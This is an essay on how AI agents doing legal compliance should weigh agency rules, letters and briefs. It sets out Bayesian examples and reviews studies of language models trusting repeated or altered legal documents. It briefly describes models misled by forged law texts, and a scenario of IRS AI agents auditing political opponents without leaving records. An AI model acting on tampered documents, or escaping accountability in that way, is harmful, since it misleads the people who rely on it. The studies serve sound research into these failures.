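The tax standard is attractive as a test for software because it is objective and does not depend on what the taxpayer believes. But two opposite positions can both have substantial authority, so an agent that aimed only to meet the standard could choose whichever saved its principal more money. The standard is therefore a poor way to decide what the law most likely requires, though it makes sense for deciding whom to penalize.

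### How an agent's position differs from a judge's

A judge's decision settles the case, and a higher court's decision can settle the law, but the payroll agent's conclusion does neither. The APA requires reviewing courts to decide questions of law, but it places no such duty on an employer's software. The agent therefore has no reason to value independent judgment for its own sake. If relying on an agency's long experience makes the agent's predictions more accurate, the agent should rely on it, even where a judge should not.

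The agent also has to act before any court has ruled. A judge hears both sides, usually after someone has established the facts, but the payroll agent hears mainly from an employer who wants a smaller wage bill. The employees who sleep at their clients' homes are not there to answer. An agency's reading can partly make up for their absence, because the agency may have heard from employees in other investigations.

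But the agent has choices that a judge lacks. An importer's agent that is unsure how to classify a day planner can ask Customs for a ruling before the goods arrive. The payroll agent can pay for the disputed hours this month while a lawyer checks the law. A judge has to decide for one side or the other, so doubt about the law is often a bigger problem in court than in a payroll office.

Errors also spread differently among AI agents. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) warns of a "legal monoculture", in which many agents run on a few underlying models and so share the same legal values and mistakes. He was writing about agents that draft legislation and judicial opinions, but the concern applies equally to agents that only try to comply with the law.

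Suppose 10,000 employers must decide how the law treats sleeping time. If each consults a different lawyer, and each lawyer independently has a one-in-ten chance of getting it wrong, about 1,000 employers will make the mistake. Their practices will differ from the other employers', which may lead someone to ask a court. If all 10,000 use copies of one agent with the same chance of error, the expected number of mistakes is still 1,000, but the employers will all be right or all be wrong. If they are all wrong, no difference in their practices will alert anyone to the mistake.

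If AI agents deferred to agencies, thousands of them could still repeat a mistake from a single agency letter. But because the letter is public and the agency can withdraw it, that mistake would be easier to find and correct than one from a model's training, which may not be written down anywhere.

Courts could create the same problem. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a single trial judge whose ruling changes how every law-following agent reads a statute. To guard against one judge's eccentric views, they suggest sending disputes about the law that governs these agents to panels of trial judges chosen at random from around the country.

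### A procedure in five steps

An agent acting for a company or a private individual could handle an agency document as follows.

1. Establish whether the document binds this principal. The agent checks that the document is genuine and still in force, that it covers the principal, and that no controlling court decision has displaced it.
2. If the document binds the principal, comply. If compliance looks seriously mistaken or harmful, stop and escalate the question to a person who can decide whether to challenge it.
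3. If the document does not bind the principal, treat it as evidence of how a court would read the statute. The agency's reasons, its knowledge of the facts and the length of time it has held the view normally matter more than the form of the document.
4. Discount repeated copies of one source.
5. Weigh the cost of error each way. This includes losses to people other than the principal, and it leaves out the chance that nobody will find out.

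The first step requires a thorough search. The tax penalty rules in a 2011 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations (*26 CFR 1.6662-3*) treat a taxpayer's disregard of a rule as reckless if the taxpayer makes little or no effort to find out whether it exists when a reasonable person would have tried. An agent that can search every published regulation in minutes has less excuse than a person for missing one.

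In the first step, the agent also has to separate rules that require something from rules that only permit it. A rule that employers must pay for sleeping time leaves the company no choice. A rule that they need not pay still allows the company to pay, and it may not protect the company if it doesn't pay and employees sue. The agent should therefore treat a permissive rule as evidence of how a court would read the statute, unless Congress gave the agency the power to define the term.

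Escalation in the second step has to be selective. As the Institute for Law & AI points out, an agent that consulted a lawyer on every legal question would lose much of its efficiency. The proceedings mention "algorithmic resignation", in which an organization limits the machine's help and leaves a decision to people, depending on factors such as how uncertain the case is. A binding rule that seems wrong is a good candidate for human decision, because the decision to resist it is rare and can expose the principal to serious penalties.

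A person who decides to resist an agency's reading of the law can often do so openly. Under *26 CFR 1.6662-4*, a taxpayer can disclose a position on Form 8275 or 8275-R, and must identify the rule in question on the form to be protected from the penalty for disregarding it. An AI agent could prepare that form for the taxpayer to sign, but it should not quietly leave the rule out of its calculations.

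### The procedure in numbers

Suppose the payroll agent has read the statute and the cases and estimates a 0.40 probability that a court would adopt the stricter reading, which counts sleeping hours as work. It then finds a document in which the Department of Labor adopts that reading.

How much the document should change the agent's view depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the Department would take the stricter view if a court would agree with it, divided by the probability that it would do so if a court would not. Suppose that, when making a final rule, the Department would choose the stricter reading 90 percent of the time where courts would agree and 30 percent of the time where they would not, for a ratio of 3. If the Department is less careful in letters, the second figure might be 60 percent, for a ratio of 1.5. In a brief, where the Department is arguing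 for a side, it might be 75 percent, for a ratio of 1.2.

The agent multiplies its starting odds by the ratio. A starting probability of 0.40 is odds of 2 to 3. A final rule has a ratio of 3, so it raises the odds to 6 to 3, or a probability of 0.67.

| What the agent finds | Department takes stricter view when courts would agree | Department takes stricter view when courts would disagree | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the stricter reading |
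|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agency document | – | – | – | 0.40 |
| Final rule | 90% | 30% | 3 | 0.67 |
| Opinion letter | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| Amicus brief | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 0.44 |
| Opinion letter and a second letter copying it | – | – | 1.5 | 0.50 |

The second letter adds nothing, because an official who copies the first would have written the same thing whether or not the reading was right. An agent that counted both letters in full would reach a probability of 0.60, and one that counted ten copies the same way would reach 0.97. Software that searches large collections of documents can easily make this mistake. Repetition is evidence when officials had reason to reconsider the reading, for example because a court had criticized it or a new administration had reviewed it. If the second letter followed a fresh study and had its own ratio of 1.2, the probability would rise to 0.55.

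The agent can also double-count reasons. If the letter's arguments have already persuaded the agent to move from 0.40 to 0.50, it should not move again just because an agency signed the letter. A further increase makes sense only if the signature is evidence of something the arguments leave out, such as experience from thousands of investigations.

An agency's usual leanings matter too. On these figures, the Department's letters take the stricter view more often than not even when courts would disagree, so a strict letter is weak evidence. A lenient letter from the Department would be much stronger evidence, because the Department would write one 40 percent of the time where courts favored the lenient reading and only 10 percent of the time where they favored the stricter one. Finding such a letter would lower the probability of the stricter reading from 0.40 to 0.14. An enforcement agency's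 concession can therefore be stronger evidence than its demand, even though both come in the same form.

To decide what to do about a letter or a brief, the agent also needs to know what each mistake would cost. Suppose the disputed hours come to $10,000. If the company pays and a court would have sided with it, it has spent that money unnecessarily. If it withholds the money and a court sides with the employees, it owes the wages anyway, plus, say, $12,000 in damages and legal fees. The company loses less on average by paying whenever the probability that a court would adopt the stricter reading is above 10,000/22,000, or about 0.45.

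With the opinion letter, the probability is 0.50, just above that line, and the expected loss is $5,000 from paying and $6,000 from withholding. With the brief, the probability is 0.44, just below the line, and the expected losses are about $5,560 and $5,330. That $230 gap is too small to trust when the probabilities are guesses, and the calculation ignores the employees. If going without the wages until a court rules would cost them another $3,000, the expected loss from withholding in the brief's case rises to about $6,670, and the agent should recommend paying in both cases.

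These figures assume that a court will rule on the question. If the agent also multiplied the company's losses by the chance that an employee would sue, withholding would nearly always look better, because most underpaid people never go to court. The agent would then be helping the company get away with breaking the law instead of finding out what the law requires.

### Why the rule does not depend on its number

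If Congress gave the Department power to make binding rules on the subject, the company must follow the final rule regardless of how likely the agent thinks the stricter reading is to be correct. Suppose the agent had started with a probability of only 0.05 for that reading. The rule would raise it to 0.14, so the agent would still think the Department was probably wrong. But the company would have to pay for the sleeping hours until a court or the Department set the rule aside.

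An employer who breaks a mistaken rule may win when the government sues, so a company with an 86 percent chance of winning might sometimes reasonably take the risk. Companies do challenge rules. But the company's managers should make that choice, knowing the penalties and able to explain their decision. If the agent made it automatically, every copy of the agent would make it at once, and thousands of employers might stop obeying a rule that no court had reviewed. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that, at least under some laws, a law-following agent should refuse every action it predicts may be unlawful, largely because it is hard to predict how a law will apply to particular facts. That reason has less force where a binding rule plainly covers the case.

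The ratios in the table are much less certain than the duty to comply, and nobody has measured them. In Barnett and Walker's count, rules did no better than letters when courts did not apply *Chevron*. If form makes no difference, the rule should have the same ratio as the letter and raise the probability only to 0.50. If agencies put their bolder readings into rules, its ratio could be even lower. But a rule that rests on detailed evidence from home-care workers might deserve a ratio above 3.

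An agency's reading can influence the court as well as inform the agent. A judge who gives the Department's rule *Skidmore* weight becomes a little more likely to adopt its reading, whether or not that reading was the best one. The courts of appeals disagree about *Skidmore*, so an agent that predicts court decisions might use a higher ratio for a rule in San Francisco, in the Ninth Circuit, than in Houston, in the Fifth, even though the statute means the same thing in both places.

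Given these disputes, the agent should try several ratios and see whether its recommendation changes. With the employees' $3,000 included, the company should pay whenever the probability is above 0.40, so any ratio above 1 gives the same recommendation. If the recommendation does change, the question is worth taking to a lawyer.

### An agent that works for the agency

Agencies use AI agents too, and these may have to follow the agency's readings when an outside agent would not. An agent that processes imports for Customs has to apply a ruling letter to the importer who received it, even if it expects a court to disagree. An agent working for a rival importer can treat the same letter as evidence. The first step of the procedure therefore leads to different results for the two agents.

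O'Keefe and colleagues explain that the president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, but usually leaves this power to the Attorney General, who leaves it to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. Courts give the Office's opinions little weight. Mittal (2015) found that the Supreme Court had consistently resisted deferring to them under its established doctrines, and had at most cited them as evidence of historical practice. An opinion from the Office can therefore control what a tax agency's AI agent does while giving it almost no help in predicting how a court will rule.

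This creates a conflict if the agent concludes that a binding opinion is wrong. O'Keefe and his co-authors leave open whether a statute could make government agents refuse to follow an interpretation the president had adopted, or whether that would intrude on the president's authority. Until this is settled, the agent should probably pause and refer the conflict to a human official. Pausing can hurt people, such as someone waiting for a benefit payment, but it leaves the decision with a person who can be held accountable for it.

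The third step of the procedure, treating the agency's reading as evidence, does not work when the agency has asked the agent to help form that reading. If the agent became more confident in a draft because officials favored it, it would be presenting their own opinion to them as support for the draft. *Agencies' Obligation to Interpret the Statute* (Saiger 2016) argues that an agency whose readings receive deference has a duty to adopt the reading it believes is best, rather than any reasonable one. Saiger wrote while *Chevron* was in force. Without that deference, an agency has a practical reason to do the same, because a court will look for the best reading anyway. The agent would help most by giving its assessment before it learns which answer officials prefer.

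If an agency publishes a reading of the law that its AI agent largely wrote, a company's agent running on the same model may find the reasoning unusually persuasive. The company's agent should not count its agreement as independent support for the reading, since both agents may be making the same error.

Outsiders also need to be able to see how a government agent reached its decisions. Lawfare describes how AI agents at the Internal Revenue Service could single out political opponents for tax audits and leave no record of a conscious decision to challenge. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* would have courts defer to an agency that had scrutinized its AI and documented the results, though a challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias the agency's tests had missed. Such scrutiny would make these abuses easier to detect. As a reason to accept a legal reading,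 however, it has the same weakness as notice and comment, because a system can pass the agency's tests and still misread the statute.

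## Can language models tell which documents carry authority?

The payroll agent has to identify what kind of document it is reading before it can decide how far to trust the document. If it mistakes an opinion letter for a final rule, it will tell the company to obey something that isn't binding, and if it makes the reverse mistake, it may advise the company to ignore a legal duty. Researchers have tested how language models respond to conflicting sources and to altered laws, but apparently no published experiment has tested how they respond to an agency's rules, letters and briefs.

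### Reading form from public records

The Federal Register contains several clues to a document's authority. It sorts documents into rules, proposed rules, notices and other categories, and an "Action" line near the top of each document describes what the agency is doing. A final rule cites the statute that gives the agency its power, and it normally changes numbered sections of the Code of Federal Regulations. A docket number leads to the agency's file, where an AI agent can look for the proposal and the public comments. Guidance documents often include a statement that they do not bind the public.

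Each clue can mislead on its own. The Administrative Conference (ACUS) only makes recommendations, yet it publishes them in the Federal Register. One notice from January 2022 even has an authority line, "Authority: 5 U.S.C. 595", which cites part of the statute that established the Conference (ACUS, 2022). A docket number doesn't prove that a document is a rule, because an agency can invite comments on guidance. The word "binding" can also mislead, as the customs rulings in *Mead* showed.

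Publication in the Federal Register may also become a weaker sign that a document is binding. In a notice in the Federal Register (2022), ACUS urged agencies to consider publishing changes of wide public interest there even when the law does not require it, and to announce new guidance there. That would help people who struggle to follow hundreds of thousands of pages of agency documents a year, but it would put more nonbinding material beside the rules.

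A single document can also mix binding and explanatory text. An agency usually explains a final rule before setting out the words that will enter the Code, and only those words bind as a regulation. An agent that searches for passages resembling its question may find a sentence of explanation and miss the binding text. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), a critique of such searches in law, warns that a fragment cut off from its document can suggest a nonexistent rule or hide a real condition. Headings do not reliably show which text binds, since the rule in *Coke* was labeled "Interpretations" and the Court still treated it as binding.

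Withdrawn guidance often stays online, sometimes for good reason. A lawyer handling a dispute about wages from 2019 may need to know how the department read the law then. But an agent preparing this month's payroll needs to notice the withdrawal, which may appear on a different page. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* argues that a system with no record of how legal norms come into force, change and lapse cannot distinguish a valid norm from one that is merely common in its texts. Such a system could easily rank an old letter that hundreds of websites quote above the short notice withdrawing it.

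Even an accurate copy may lack official status. According to the Federal Register's website, the text it displays is not an official legal edition and does not give the public legal notice. Each page links to an official PDF on govinfo.gov, another government site. Private sites also republish the material, as Justia does with ACUS's *Adoption of Recommendation* (2022). These copies are useful, but a forger could imitate their layout. An agent that receives a supposed rule from a user should therefore look up the document number on the official site and compare the texts, without following any link in the copy.

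Ordinary software can do much of this checking before a language model reads anything. It can record each document's category, date and number, and flag any with no official match. The model still has to decide which passages are binding, whether they apply to the company and whether a later document has superseded them.

### How models choose between sources

In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), Schuster, Gautam and Markert gave thirteen publicly downloadable language models 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and things. A model might see one table from a government registry and another from a newspaper, giving different nationalities for the same person, and have to choose between them. The researchers measured how much the source labels changed the probability of each answer. Eleven of the thirteen models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to both private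 individuals and social media users, and the combined ranking put government first.

Repetition reversed this preference. When the researchers showed a social media user's table twice and a conflicting government table once, all thirteen models favored the repeated claim. The average shift was about 30 percentage points, rising to about 34 when two different users made the claim in separate tables, but it was only 6 when the researchers named both users above a single table. The models responded mainly to repeated text and much less to the number of people who supported the claim.

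Instructing models to consider credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually did not fully restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues had more success with additional training. In one small model, training combined with an instruction about credibility cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2 percent while preserving at least 72.5 percent of the model's original preference between sources.

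The payroll agent faces the same danger when law firms and employers' associations copy one opinion letter. Its designers could tell it to discount the copies, but this experiment suggests that they should also group the copies before giving them to the model. Schuster and colleagues caution that removing duplicates is harder in real collections than in their tables. Their facts also included no legal reasoning, and they treated government as one kind of source, so the results do not show whether a model would prefer a regulation to a letter.

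Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, came closer to isolating the effect of a label. They showed twelve models from six providers two versions of the same news story or research paper, attributed to different sources, and asked which was better. They ran a similar test with online shops. Several models strongly and consistently preferred some sources over others, and these preferences were generally stronger in larger models.

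Some of the preferences were sensible. The models chose papers attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 percent of the time on health but only 19 percent on computer vision. Other preferences depended on how the researchers described the source. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80 percent of the time under its name and 53 percent under its X handle. Models also responded differently to a source's age in years and its founding date, though both convey the same information. A model might similarly treat "Wage and Hour Division opinion letter" and "letter signed by the Administrator" as different kinds of authority.

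The rankings of sources that models gave when asked directly often differed from the choices they made when comparing content, so asking a model which sources it trusts would not reliably show which ones it favors. Khan and colleagues also told models to disregard the source, but this was largely ineffective. A company that tells its AI agent to ignore the form of a nonbinding document should therefore check that the agent does so.

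### Altered and outdated law

Earlier legal tests for language models, such as LegalBench in 2023, mostly supplied the relevant law and assumed it was still valid. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, tested models on how one law affects another. They used AI to write 1,127 multiple-choice questions about pairs of European Union legal acts from 1953 to 2025. In some pairs one act repealed the other, and in others it corrected the other act or extended the period for which it applied.

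Seven models answered the questions without documents, then with the genuine documents, and then with altered ones. The altered documents changed details such as effective dates, exceptions or the relationship between provisions, and pointed towards a wrong answer without stating it. The prompt allowed models to discount material that seemed incomplete, irrelevant or misleading. A comparable test used medical questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Random guessing would score about 25 percent on the legal questions.

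| Model | Law, no documents | Law, genuine documents | Law, altered documents | Medicine, altered passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 43.7 | 79.8 | 17.7 | 11.0 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 | 18.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 | 11.9 |
| Mistral-3 14B | 53.4 | 87.3 | 19.5 | 13.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9 | 88.4 | 13.7 | 51.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 | 54.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 | 18.8 |

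Six of the seven models did worse than random guessing on the legal questions when given altered documents. A few alterations caused most of the drop in accuracy. GPT-OSS 20B answered 88.4 percent of the questions correctly with genuine documents but 35.7 percent when the researchers had altered a fifth of the text.

Molfetta and colleagues conclude that models are especially prone to trust false authority in law. Their figures support this for the two GPT-OSS models, which did far better with altered medical passages than with altered legal ones. But Gemini did badly in both fields, and the four smallest models did worse in medicine. They also found that altered documents misled larger models more easily. Llama was misled least, but it made the least use of genuine documents too, so it may have relied less on documents in general.

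The low scores don't quite show that the models misunderstood legal hierarchy. A lawyer given a convincing forgery of an obscure regulation, and no other copy to compare it with, would probably also get the answer wrong. When given both genuine acts, Gemini correctly answered 98.8 percent of the questions about express repeals. The practical danger is that an agent may have a false copy, or only the older of two documents. Searching official records can fix either problem, but using a model that reads the same pages better might not.

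Two other tests cover related skills. *CrossLex* (2026) gives models one set of facts and the conclusions that different legal systems would reach. Models often picked the right conclusions but failed to match each one to its legal system. That mistake would matter to a home-care company operating in several states. *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025) tested whether models could write citations in the standard American legal format. Their accuracy was 60.2 percent for printed federal statutes and 6.6 percent for electronic ones. Those scores measure formatting, so a model that cites a statute badly could still correctly rank it above a letter.

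None of these experiments tested the strongest models available in late 2026. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, though several of the problems were worse in the larger models tested.

### Disagreement over the same rule

Two agents can identify a document correctly and still disagree about what it requires. Luxi He and colleagues measured such disagreement in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*. They adapted 56 rules from the principles the AI company Anthropic wrote for its model Claude, and asked five open-weight models whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with them.

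In a sample of 1,000 conversations, at least one model disagreed with the rest more than half the time on 20 of the 56 rules. On some rules, including one requiring a reply to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened more than 85 percent of the time. The models generally read the rules broadly unless the researchers told them otherwise.

He and colleagues then tested the five most disputed rules on 5,000 conversations. Each model judged the conversations first without advice on interpretation and then with each of twelve strategies adapted from legal practice. One strategy resembled textualism, another resembled purposivism, and the rest came from more specific principles that judges use. The researchers measured disagreement by entropy, which is zero when all the models give the same judgment and rises as their judgments split more evenly.

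Disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no strategy to follow. Many strategies reduced disagreement over a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few reduced it over the rule about humanity's benefit. Having a model rewrite ambiguous rules also made judgments more consistent.

The study gives some reason to expect that two payroll agents would grade the same agency letter differently, and that agreeing on a method of interpretation would bring them closer. It does not show that a shared method would make them more accurate, because five models can all make the same mistake. The rules were also vaguer than most statutory provisions, and the researchers chose the five rules with the most disagreement to reduce. They gave no model an agency's reading of a statute. The rewriting experiment is a poor substitute because it changed the rule itself,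 while an opinion letter leaves the statute unchanged.

### Official answers from chatbots

Some agencies answer legal questions through software. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) offers an Interactive Tax Assistant, and U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services has a chatbot called Emma. *Simplexity in Automated Legal Guidance* (Blank and Osofsky 2025) reports on a study of such tools across every federal agency from 2019 through 2023. Lawsky explains in *The Automated Legal Guidance Effect* that a program uses what a person enters to select text that somebody wrote in advance, so the tools in the study do not necessarily compose their own answers.

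In *Simplexity*, Blank and Osofsky (2025) use the title term for government explanations that present the law as clear and simple without pointing out its complexity or actually simplifying it. A short answer may omit an exception or turn a vague standard into a firm rule, which can lead a taxpayer to miss a deduction or claim one the law does not allow.

Osofsky described the systems' problems at a book event in November 2025 (Graedon, 2026). She said they get answers wrong "a fair number of times", but gave no measured error rate. Typically only two or three employees build and maintain a tool, and they do not always hear about changes in the law. Agencies mainly check whether users were satisfied and how often the tool answered "I don't know". Both measures favor tools that give definite answers, even when the law is unsettled.

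Someone who follows an automated tool's answer about the law may still have to pay a penalty. ACUS's *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022) notes that agencies generally maintain that users cannot rely on these tools. It adds that people may do so anyway, because a user who has typed in the facts of her own case may assume that the answer accounts for all of them.

ACUS recommended that agencies give users a dated record of the exchange and prominently announce if they may depart from the tool's answers, including when they impose penalties. It also asked agencies to consider whether good-faith reliance should be a defense. Blank and Osofsky had proposed that agencies protect people who reasonably relied on a wrong answer from penalties, but Graedon reports that ACUS did not adopt this.

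An AI agent can use a government chatbot to find the relevant statute or rule, and should save a record of the exchange. The chatbot's answer may add nothing to a publication the agent already has. The agent can also change one important fact and ask again. If the answer stays the same when it should change under the law, the chatbot has probably ignored that fact. The agent's own language model may also need to be checked for trusting the chatbot too readily, since most of the models in the Schuster experiment favored government sources over individuals, and the chatbot is labeled as a government source.

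### A matched-document test

In a direct test, researchers could show a model the same agency reading as a final rule, an opinion letter and a brief. They would write perhaps fifty legal questions about invented statutes, so that the model could not remember the answers. Each statute would let a department make binding rules. Before seeing any agency document, the model would estimate for each question the probability that a court would adopt the stricter of two readings.

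The model would then see the department adopt the stricter reading in a rule, a letter or a brief. The labels, document numbers and opening lines would change, but the reasons would stay the same, word for word. In a separate session for each version, the model would answer two questions: whether the company must comply until a court sets the document aside, and how likely a court would be to adopt the reading if it interpreted the statute independently. The first answer should be yes for the rule and no for the letter and the brief, however weak the reasoning.

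In the next stage, the researchers would vary how much reasoning the document gives. Each form would appear once with a full argument and once with a bare conclusion, making six versions. A condition with no document would bring the total to seven. Asking fifty questions five times under each condition would produce 1,750 estimates per model. The table gives invented average results for two models that both start at a probability of 0.40.

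| Form | Model A, full reasons | Model A, bare conclusion | Model B, full reasons | Model B, bare conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final rule | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Opinion letter | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Brief | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

Model A responds mainly to form, and Model B mainly to reasons. For Model A, relabeling a fully reasoned letter as a rule raises the estimate from 0.50 to 0.75, which triples the odds, while removing the reasons from the rule lowers the estimate by only 5 points. For Model B, the same relabeling raises the odds by about 9 percent, while removing the reasons from the rule lowers the estimate by 18 points.

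Model A's preference for rules may be justified. It may reflect an assumption that public comment tested the rule, or that agencies save their most plausible readings for rules. To exclude these explanations, a prompt could state that nobody submitted a comment and that the department chose the document's form at random. If Model A's odds still tripled, it would be responding to the label.

The researchers should also have the model recommend what to pay the employees, because Khan and colleagues found that models' stated rankings can differ from their choices. Other versions could test whether the model correctly identifies a document's form. One might give a letter the heading of a final rule but a document number that leads to a notice, and another might add a withdrawal on a separate page. A model that could search a set of records would pass only if it found the conflict and changed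 its answer about compliance.

Invented statutes cannot show how much weight procedural formality deserves in real cases. To measure that, the researchers would need disputes that courts decided without deference after the model's training ended, so that the model could not have learned the results. Few such decisions exist so far, and a model that predicted them well might be good at reading statutes but not at weighing agencies' interpretations of them.
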